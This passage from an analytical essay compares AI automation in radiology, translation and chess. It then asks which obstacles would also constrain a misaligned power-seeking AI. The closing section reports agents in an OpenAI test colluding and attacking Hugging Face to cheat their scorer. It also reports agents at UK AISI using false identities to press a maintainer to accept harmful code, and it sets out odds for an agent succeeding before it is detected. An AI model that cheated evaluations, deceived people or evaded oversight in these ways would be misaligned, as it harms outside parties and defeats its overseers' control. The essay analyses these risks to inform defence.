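| 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 4.8 times |
| 9 | 9.2 times |
| 10 | 100 times |

If AI mastered one step a year, output would take five years to double, then jump elevenfold in the tenth year. Anyone extrapolating from the first five years would badly underestimate the tenth. Progress in real jobs will be less regular, because the last steps are probably the hardest and could take AI a long time to master.

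Jones and Tonetti similarly find that most US productivity growth after 1950 came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had automated no further tasks after that year, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, or 57% with a lower value of σ. The estimate is shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they call heroic.

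In their simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and in the extreme case where machines eventually do every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model predicts explosive growth until some limit outside the model stops it. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the rate in the slow one and much faster than the economy is growing now.

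Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, and that people must still decide which calculation a computer should do and which hypothesis to test. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, so the two disagree mostly about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which the theory of weak links can't settle.

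Output figures may give little warning of a jump. In the slower simulation, an economy where people always keep 3% of the tasks looks the same for 75 years as one where machines eventually do everything. A better early sign would be the share of finished work that no person has handled. At the software company, the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, though the developers who submitted them still chose what to build.

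## Radiology, translation and chess as precedents

Machines became good at reading X-rays, translating text and playing chess years before they could do much office work. All three professions survive, but in different conditions. Radiologists are scarce and highly paid, many translators do duller work for lower fees, and chess professionals make a living from a game that phones play better than they do. Comparing them helps show which obstacles to automation persist.

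### Hinton's forecast for radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. It was reasonable to expect automation in radiology because scans are digital and researchers can compare a program's answer with a confirmed diagnosis. In 2017 the model CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

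*This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, February 2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology.

Yet demand for radiologists grew. In the Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

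The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* gives 28,700 radiologists in 2025, with median pay of $420,860. It projects that their number will grow 3% by 2035, the same rate as for all occupations. Hinton later conceded that his forecast had been too broad, according to tportal's *Ova profesija trebala je među prvima 'nestati' zbog AI-a. Dogodilo se suprotno*.

### Test sets and hospitals

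AI has automated little of radiology partly because the tools performed worse in hospitals than in tests. Most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of US scans. A model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from another hospital, where the equipment or the patients may differ. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

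Breast screening shows how long such a problem can go unnoticed. In the 1990s, programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms helped doctors in trials. The FDA approved the technology in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms.

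In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the malignant tumours, while a different group who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many doctors seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clean. Medicare's extra payment supported the software for 17 years, until 2018, even though it did little for patients. Wide adoption is therefore weak evidence that a tool works.

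Newer systems have done much better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, read most of them. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, though a person still read every mammogram.

Many other tools save less time or none. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection tools can slow doctors down because they have to check every flag. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that some new practices that call themselves "AI-native" claim to make radiologists more efficient.

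### The rest of the job, and who signs

In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpretation instantly, each radiologist could therefore handle about 1.6 times as many scans. Tasks that still need people usually limit the gains from automation in this way.

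A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. For a radiologist who spends 90% of the day reading, the same calculation gives a tenfold increase. The 36% figure is old and covers only hospital staff, so it probably overstates how much the other tasks protect the profession today.

The law protects radiologists more reliably. Makers of assistive tools need only show the FDA that their product matches one already on the market, since a doctor still reads the scan. Makers of tools that work without a doctor must also show that the tool will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is one of the few to pass. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor.

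Malpractice insurers are another obstacle. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers' contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR deals with this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics followed the instructions.

Some hospital executives think such rules are now the main thing keeping radiologists in work. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece that disagrees, quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". David Lubarsky, who runs another hospital network and appeared on a panel with Katz, made a narrower claim. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him as saying that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative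 scans from low-risk patients.

Lubarsky's figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every scan negative would be right about all the scans that really were negative. A hospital also needs to know how many diseased patients the AI would send home, which the figure doesn't show. Rad AI sells software to radiologists, so it has an interest in the profession's survival.

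El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* puts radiologists' average error rate at 3% to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. An AI could have a lower average error rate and still make some mistakes that no radiologist would make. Doctors would then have to find a few bad readings among many good ones, which people do badly, as the mammogram trial showed.

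### Faster scans, more scans

When a machine makes a task cheaper, customers may buy more of it. Suppose each unit of a service needs half as much human work, and its price also halves. Total human work rises by 50% if customers buy three times as much, but falls by 25% if they buy one and a half times as much. Economists call demand elastic when the quantity bought grows by a larger proportion than the price falls, and in this simple case jobs grow only if demand is elastic. The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

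Radiology went through a similar change before AI, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and by 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%.

Digitisation mainly reduced the wait for results, rather than the price of a scan. The median time to report an X-ray for a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors order more scans when the results arrive in time to be useful.

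Together, these figures show that radiologists' total work could have risen or fallen. With 60% more scans, it would have risen about 26% if every kind of scan had sped up as much as X-rays did in Vancouver, but fallen about 19% if every kind had sped up as much as CT did. Combining one hospital's productivity with national demand is crude, but it shows why more scans don't guarantee more jobs.

### Machine translation from 1954 to ChatGPT

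Translators had a longer warning. According to Frey, an Oxford economist, the first significant attempt at machine translation was made in 1954 on an IBM computer. Funding shrank after an official US report in 1966 cast doubt on the idea's feasibility. Babel Fish put free translation on the web in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006 and became a mobile app in 2010.

By 2026 people were using Google Translate for about a trillion words a month, according to a BBC analysis reported in Таралеж's *Ерата на AI*. That much work would take 20 million human translators, each translating 2,500 words a day for 20 days a month. Demand for translation therefore grew enormously as the price fell, but machines did nearly all of the extra work because most users accept the result without a translator's check. In radiology, by contrast, a doctor has to read almost every additional scan.

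The quality of machine translation still varies by language and type of text. François Yvon, a specialist at the French research agency CNRS, expects a well-trained system to match the French idiom for heavy rain, literally "it is raining ropes", with the English "raining cats and dogs". He is less sure that it would find the right idiom in Indonesian. A comparison of error rates across many language pairs would be better evidence than one expert's doubt.

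Even translation between common language pairs can go wrong where the text depends on specialist knowledge or context. A legal translator checking an AI's work found that it had used "applicant" for the French term for a plaintiff. Arab48 describes a German version of an academic book in which the machine translated "Capital", meaning Marx's book, as the word for a capital city.

AI does better at translating easier material, such as Wikipedia articles. One organisation that translates these articles has an AI write a draft and a translator check every sentence. Its founder says editors had to rework much of the text two or three years ago but now often change almost nothing.

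### Translators who were never hired

Llanos-Paredes and Frey measured the effect of the earlier tools by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. Where people used Google Translate more after 2010, translator employment grew less. They checked the result with placebo tests and an instrumental variable, a statistical method for separating cause from coincidence. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. Since the United States had 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, the profession might have been over a third larger.

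The translation company wxrks objects that the study relies on searches for Google Translate, while most paid translation comes from large companies that buy it through agencies. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact number, since a translator in Ohio may have a client in California, and local searches are a poor guide to what that client uses. But such mismatches would usually obscure a real relationship, and it is harder to see how they would create a false one that passed the placebo tests.

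Growth in the national count of interpreters and translators also slowed at about the right time. Employers had 25,410 of them in May 2004, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*. The number grew by 9.5% a year to reach 47,950 in the May 2011 edition. Over the next seven years it grew by only 2.5% a year, to 57,140 in the May 2018 survey.

A broader official series includes the self-employed. The table shows its totals for 2016, 2023 and 2025. The 2016 and 2023 figures come from the industry news site Slator and its April 2025 update, and the 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The last two columns are calculated from these totals and the published percentages of self-employed workers.

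| Year | All interpreters and translators | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | about 15,000 | about 53,200 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | about 25,100 | about 53,200 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | about 20,700 | about 53,200 |

The total fell by 6% in two years, and virtually all of the loss was among the self-employed. The number of employees was about the same as in 2016, though it may have risen and fallen in between, so employee figures alone would not show the decline. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) finds that translators' share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak.

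The fall is probably steeper among people who translate text than these counts show, because the counts include interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, and video relay services are increasing demand for sign-language interpreters. Some employers have made deep cuts. HK01's *翻譯員遭AI搶飯碗收入暴跌70% 業者揭潤飾文稿真相* cites the International Monetary Fund's managing director as saying that the fund went from 200 translators and interpreters to 50.

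### The same job title with worse work

Many translators who kept their work now do a different job, post-editing, in which an agency translates the text by machine and pays them to correct the result. In 2023 post-editing cost customers about 40% less than ordinary translation, according to Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, and it was one reason few translators had lost their jobs.

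Fees have since fallen sharply for some translators. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Another translator said agencies in her field had cut rates by about half. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, finds thorough post-editing two or three times harder than translating because he has to examine both texts at once. Some companies are dropping human editors altogether.

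A survey is consistent with these individual accounts. In 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, found that more than a third of translators had lost work to generative AI and 43% had lost income, according to 自由財經's *AI搶走飯碗了！CNN揭從事「這工作」猶如自掘墳墓*. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares could be lower.

Official pay figures look better because they leave out the self-employed. In May 2025 the median interpreter or translator earned $60,170, 18% more than the median of $50,980 for all occupations. In 2016 the gap was 25%. WageDex, which compiles official data, shows that translators' median pay rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, while pay in the median occupation rose by 24.5%. The Financial Times describes translators' typical wages as below the average for the whole economy. This can be true even though their median pay is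 above the overall median, because high earners raise an average more than a median.

So most translation jobs survived, but the work lost much of its value to translators. A survey of executives about whether AI has changed employment would miss most of this, especially if the people affected are freelancers.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. For some years afterwards, a person working with a chess program could still play better than either could alone. In 1998 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than skill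 at chess.

In chess, humans working with engines had only a temporary advantage over engines alone, but many people have since used this story to argue that humans with AI will always beat AI alone. A human partner helps only if they are right more often than wrong when they disagree with the engine. The best engines are now rated at least 700 points above the best human players. If the two rating scales were comparable, the standard formula would predict that the human scores less than 2% of the points in a match, so overruling the engine would nearly always be a mistake.

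Human partners remained useful to chess engines for perhaps 10 to 20 years after Deep Blue. There is little direct evidence on exactly when they stopped helping, because few tournaments tested it. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all games now end in draws. This could mean that the humans add nothing, or that both sides already play almost perfectly. Either way, a skilled human partner now seldom turns a draw into a win.

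Professional chess players remain because spectators and sponsors pay to see people compete. The 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million. An engine could play better moves in every game, but a player who used one would be cheating. There is no good official count of chess professionals, so nobody can say precisely how employment has changed.

This is weak evidence about work that people buy for its result. A client who needs a contract in Spanish doesn't want to watch somebody translate it. Chess involves such work too. A player preparing an opening wants the best moves, whoever finds them, and relies on an engine for them. Human assistants still help choose openings that suit the player, but the engine does most of the calculation.

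### What protected each profession

| | Radiology | Translation | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand as costs fall | More scans, and doctors read nearly all of them | Far more text, mostly without a translator | Cheap analysis, with continued interest in human games |
| Legal protection | Licences, FDA rules and malpractice cover | Little outside the courts | None, but tournaments ban engines |
| Complementary tasks | Nearly two thirds of the time in one hospital study | Few for many freelancers | Competing in person is the job |
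| Preference for a human | Hard to separate from the legal requirement | Some, mainly in literature | Nearly complete among spectators |

Growing demand protected workers only where each extra piece of work still needed a person. The law ensures this in radiology, but translation customers can choose a machine. If a $10 machine translation is good enough for a product description, the seller does not have to pay for a human one. Interpreters and translators generally do not need a certificate, although most US states require one for court interpreters.

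The preference for human work seems fragile outside entertainment. Literary translators argue that a machine can't understand characters or their motives, and some readers may agree. But some publishers are already trying human-edited AI translations for commercial and light fiction. Patients might prefer a human radiologist, but many never meet the one who reads their scan.

Radiology therefore supports several explanations for the gap between AI's contest wins and its effect on real work: inflated test results, liability, and the tasks left for people after the machine has done its part. Translation suggests that when buyers can judge that the result is good enough and no law requires a person to do the work, better machines reduce fees first and employment later.

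### Would a general system change the outcome?

One could object that all these machines were narrow. A program that only finds lung nodules can't answer a surgeon's questions, so the radiologist kept the rest of the job. A general system might read every kind of scan, write the report and answer those questions, and we could not then predict its effect on radiologists' work from these precedents.

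The objection is partly right. If AI takes over only the 36% of radiologists' time spent on images, the number of scans has to grow by 56% to keep every radiologist busy, which is close to the growth that followed digitisation. If AI also takes over half of the remaining tasks, each radiologist can handle about three times as many scans. Demand would then have to triple, and nothing in the history of radiology suggests that it would do so quickly.

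Wu (2026) notes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some AI tools can already draft a preliminary interpretation of a scan, and argues that trainees must still learn to read scans well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Mehr News describes a paper by Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten with three scenarios for radiologists in 2035. In all three, AI reads routine scans more independently and a person keeps clinical responsibility. The scenarios differ in how many radiologists hospitals employ and what they pay them.

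A more general system doesn't remove the legal obstacles by itself. Under the rules Mousa describes, a developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval, which suits a slowly changing product better than a model that improves every few months. A malpractice policy that requires a physician's review also applies no matter how many tasks the AI can do. These rules could keep radiologists employed well after the technical reasons for employing them are gone, though the radiologists may have less to do.

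Translation changed more quickly than radiology once general models arrived. Google Translate, a narrow system, had slowed the profession's growth for more than a decade. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, the number of new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50%, according to the Financial Times. Other causes may have contributed, but the change was much faster than anything in the previous decade. This fall is probably a better guide than radiology's ten years of growth to how quickly AI will automate freelance work whose inputs and outputs are text and which no law reserves for people.

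## Which obstacles would also constrain a misaligned AI seeking power

The rules that keep radiologists in work do so because hospitals obey them, but an AI that ignored the law wouldn't need a licence or malpractice cover. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and they worry most about one that seeks power by acquiring money, computers or influence over people without authorisation. Slow automation is reassuring about this danger only if the obstacles firms face would also slow such an AI.

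### Obstacles of the task and of the deployer

Some obstacles come from the work itself and would hinder anyone who tried it. Others exist only because the firm deploying the AI has to obey the law and keep its customers.

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | Effect on a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors over long plans | The task | Long plans usually fail |
| Missing knowledge of people and places | The task | It may misjudge whom or what it is dealing with |
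| Computing power | The task | It can't run without computers |
| Human and physical work | The task | It needs people or robots to act for it |
| Liability, insurance and licences | The deployer | None, if it ignores them |
| Procurement and redesigned processes | The deployer | Little, though it still needs access |
| Customers' demand for dependable quality | The deployer | Little, where one success is enough |

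Only part of the integration obstacle would also constrain a misaligned AI. The wholesaler's agent needs access to the firm's records and a new approval rule that the staff accept. A misaligned AI that broke in would need the access but not the rule.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", for several reasons. More computing power would let an AI run more copies of itself, but a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. Developing new technology can take laboratories, experiments and staff. An AI could control automated factories and vehicles far more easily than ones that need workers, so it would depend more on people in a society that has automated little. Even a system with unlimited cognitive ability would be bound by the laws of physics, as *The Power of Intelligence* notes.

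Computing power is expensive for an AI agent that has to obtain its own. GPT-6 Astra cost about $15 an hour to run on the two Erdős problems it solved in Epoch's benchmark run. At that rate, 700 agents working around the clock would cost about $250,000 a day. They could use stolen computers instead, but the owners might notice the heavy use.

Human labor is easier to get. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion, deception and threats as ways an AI could get people to act for it. Many jobs need no deception. For example, a courier will collect a parcel without meeting the person who placed the order.

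### One success and one mistake

Reliability matters less to an attacker than to a firm, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. An agent far too unreliable for the wholesaler to use could still be dangerous if it can easily make many attempts.

A misaligned AI seeking power would need to act in secret, and its risk of exposure would build up over many actions, just as errors do over a long task. In a group of such agents, one careless member can also expose all the others.

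Most plans would involve both retries and secrecy. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, leads people to shut the agent down with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the agent succeeds before anyone stops it is

s / (s + d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the agent eventually succeeds 91% of the time when the chance of being caught on each attempt is 0.1%, half the time when it is 1%, and 9% of the time when it is 10%. So an agent that fails on nearly every attempt is still likely to succeed eventually if each attempt is more likely to succeed than to be caught. Doubling the chance of catching an attempt helps defenders exactly as much as halving its chance of success.

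Keeping power is harder than gaining it once. An agent might take over a computer through one lucky attempt, but it must then avoid discovery every day. If the chance of discovery were 1% a day, the agent would have only a 2.6% chance of remaining undiscovered for a year.

### Whether an AI would try

Carlsmith argues that the danger should be taken seriously because, by 2070, people may be able to build AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation, and may have strong incentives to do so. Aligned systems may be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned systems may then seek power, and this could continue until humanity has permanently lost control. Carlsmith's step from misalignment to power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many different goals.

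Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power doesn't determine what an agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad examines the leading arguments that agents would do this, including a mathematical one, and finds that none establishes it.

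Carlsmith has since made his own account more demanding. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague, and that one has to compare going rogue with the AI's best alternative. In simplified form, an AI has reason to go rogue when

p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of the best permitted option,

where p is its chance of success and each value depends on what the AI cares about. The value of success also has to allow for anything the AI would dislike doing along the way. If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60, it should go rogue only if its chance of success is above 60%.

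Under this rule, an obstacle that lowers the chance of success can also stop an AI from trying. Carlsmith says earlier writing often avoided the comparison by imagining a system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would risk little by trying.

The rule also shows that the other extreme is dangerous. An agent that gets nothing from the permitted option and loses nothing by failing has enough reason to break the rules even if its chance of success is tiny.

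### Hugging Face and the UK tests

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally put many agents in roughly that position. It was running a cybersecurity test whose creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be broken into in the required way, so the agents given those targets had no honest way to pass.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another then found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some agents that had little left to lose ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would help the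 rest.

The agents faced none of the deployer's obstacles. About 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so there were no customers to satisfy or contracts to sign.

But the agents did run into obstacles in the task itself. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they held back from using them because they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up. Somebody at OpenAI could have told them it didn't exist. Some agents crashed their own runs, and by 13 July they had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

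The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers. Although they gained access to some outside machines, the attack faded when a large share of OpenAI's runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended at once. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI has reported that agents broke further into its own systems between 13 and 19 July. The investigation didn't cover those break-ins, so the agents may have kept access for longer than it found.

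The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. One reader quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to these terms and called for a neutral body with full editorial independence.

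A smaller incident followed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

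Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. It remains uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real, according to the technical report Willison quotes.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because the agents were still trying to complete the task that AISI had set. Some broke the rules after a faulty prompt led them to believe that they couldn't succeed within them, but others did so even though they had the instructions they needed.

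The two incidents weaken one part of Thorstad's case. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid many of the disasters people imagine, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those already active on the message board joined in. At least one refused because it judged the attack malicious. A model can evidently recognise that something is wrong and still do it. But these agents were seeking a passing score, which is very far from seeking control over humanity, so Thorstad's main objection still stands.

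### Abilities that agents find for themselves

Firms can take months to learn how to get good work out of a model, but the agents in the OpenAI test organised themselves within days. One handed out hundreds of assignments, others passed on parts of their work, and the group developed rules for sharing tools and avoiding duplicated effort. The agents didn't always follow these rules, and some disputes turned into open conflict.

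Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. If they are right about the milestones, testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what these models could do together, even if no model was deliberately underperforming. An agent can run thousands of trials on itself to test ways of working, while an office worker who uses AI only occasionally will discover very few of them.

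### Power through access

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of AI risk pay too much attention to intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans get their power from tools. On this view, a very clever system with few permissions has little power, and people can keep it that way by monitoring and auditing it, building in automatic cut-offs, and giving it only the access its task requires (the principle of least privilege). According to oliviahelens's summary of their essay, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

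The AISI incident partly supports this view. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they didn't break out of anything. Staff ended every run within an hour of an alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. So the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can work, but even an institute that specialises in testing dangerous abilities had failed to apply them.

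It is less clear whether such controls will remain sufficient. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Firms are giving up some of that vigilance to get more out of AI. The software company that doubled its output, for example, let many more code changes through without human review. A misaligned agent would find it easier to get harmful code into a company like that than into the project whose maintainer refused it. Automation can therefore also weaken the obstacles of the task, by removing people an agent would otherwise have to rely on or deceive.

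### Use inside AI companies

The obstacles a deployer faces matter least when an AI company uses its own models. This is central to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a fictional company uses its best agents for its own AI research before the rest of the economy has adopted them. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the scenario predicted that AI agents would be better than people at virtually every task within two years.

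The argument for this order of events is strong. An AI company's work is already digital, its staff know the models well, and it needs no outside customer's approval to use them. It can also tolerate a high failure rate, because a researcher can discard a bad experiment and start another. If internal use speeds up research enough, AI could become far more capable while most other firms still see little effect.

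The obstacles in the tasks themselves remain, though, and OpenAI's own agents fail many research tasks that take a few hours. But METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that these obstacles slow internal use without preventing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can deduce a technology's effects on society from the technology alone. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, while harm from AI companions surprised most observers. This is a good reason to distrust the later parts of *AI 2027*, which involve an arms race between the United States and China. It is a weaker objection to the claim about research, because a company can automate its own experiments without much cooperation from society.

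### How far slow automation is reassuring

Slow automation is fairly good evidence against an imminent takeover by AI. Taking and keeping power over a society would probably require planning far ahead, understanding people, and controlling physical things. AI agents still have trouble with all of these at work. As long as factories and power grids need human staff, those staff can also refuse to cooperate.

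AI's limited automation of real-world work is much weaker evidence about short digital attacks that an agent can easily repeat. The July incidents, which happened while most firms still saw no effect from AI on their output, show that agents can take coordinated action against outsiders without being integrated into a business. But they don't show that agents can keep computers, money or influence once people try to take these away.

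Such incidents give people a chance to respond before the systems become more capable. OpenAI, for instance, deactivated the research model. Carlsmith calls them warning shots, and notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back sharply on nuclear power. But he thinks relying on them would be too optimistic. Punishing a model for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems should also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so incidents could become rarer even if the systems were no safer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

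The two groups of obstacles are also likely to weaken at different speeds. Agents become able to complete much longer tasks within months, while licensing rules and insurance policies change over years. For some time, AI's ability to cause harm may therefore grow faster than firms automate their work, which would make productivity figures a worse guide to the danger. A more direct measure is how long agents keep their access after people discover what they are doing, which was about an hour at AISI in July 2026.
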